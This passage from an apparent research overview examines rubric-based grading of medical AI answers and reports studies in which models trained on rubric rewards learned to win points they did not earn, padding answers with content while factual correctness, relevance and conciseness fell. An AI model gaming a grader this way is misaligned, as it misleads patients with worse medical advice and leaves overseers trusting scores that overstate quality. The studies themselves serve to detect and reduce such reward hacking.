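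A rubric can also make a grader's scores more like a physician's. On 50 LiveMedBench cases, Yan and colleagues found that rubric scores had a correlation of 0.54 with physicians' scores, compared with 0.26 for overall scores given without a rubric. Physicians seem to write better criteria than models do. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites a test in which replacing model-written criteria with expert ones made graders about 27% more accurate. The survey also describes the cost of expert rubrics as severe.

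However, a criterion written by an expert is not necessarily based on evidence. *GAPS* (2025), a rival benchmark that derives its criteria from clinical guidelines, criticizes HealthBench for giving no transparent reason for its weights and having no formal link to the strength of medical evidence.

Rubric scores are misleading as estimates of how often models get facts wrong. Yan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 classify the errors in each leading model's 100 lowest-scoring LiveMedBench answers. Hallucinations and gaps in knowledge each accounted for at most about 8%, and the most common failure was not adapting advice to the patient. But they selected those answers by rubric score, and more than three quarters of the planted errors left LiveMedBench scores unchanged, so the sample would probably leave out many answers with factual errors.

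### Training models on rubric scores

Developers also use rubric scores as rewards in training, which does not penalize the model for errors that the rubric misses. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and scientific questions with rubrics from RubricHub. Either a weak grader (GPT-4o mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) awarded the points. Three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then judged the results.

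With the weak grader, the model learned to earn points it didn't deserve. Early in the medical training, all three judges rejected 39% of the newly credited points, and by the end they rejected 65%. Typically, the answer met only part of a criterion, or the grader gave credit for something the answer only implied. With the strong grader, the judges rejected between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend.

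Even with the strong grader, a higher rubric score did not mean a better medical answer. The three judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. The next table shows how their ratings changed on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality, judged without the rubric | Change after training |
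|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics reward answers for including content and rarely penalise errors. About 90% of the points in their rubrics depend on whether an answer includes something, and only 9% on whether it is correct or avoids something undesirable. In HealthBench, the shares are 76% and 23%. After training, the model met 42.5% of the criteria for including content, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of those that penalise faults, down from 51.6%. FactGRPO's reward for factual precision created a similar incentive to pad answers with claims that were easy to support.

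The trained model's answers were longer and contained more wrong claims, but longer answers usually contain more wrong claims even if the share of claims that are wrong stays the same. The fall in the factual rating is better evidence of harm, though the ratings came from language models, which may have marked the answers down for their length. No clinician rated the answers, and each setup had only one training run.

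*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that, on HealthBench, training on question-specific criteria raised scores on such criteria. But scores on the general physician-written criteria, which were not used in training, fell below those of the untrained model. These general criteria assess whether an answer makes the right decision for the user, for example by clearly stating that they need emergency care, so the drop is not a direct measure of factual errors. The grader was again a language model.

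Better rubrics may reduce the damage. *MetaRubric* (2026) found that graders often give high scores for information that an answer does not contain, and improved results on medical tasks by explicitly checking that the information is present. *ConRub-Med* (2026) trained a model on rubrics that combine the work of several generators, and the model ranked first among open-weight models on six of nine benchmarks. One of its main results, 39% on the hard part of HealthBench, is itself a rubric score, so it could rise even if the model's answers contained more wrong doses.
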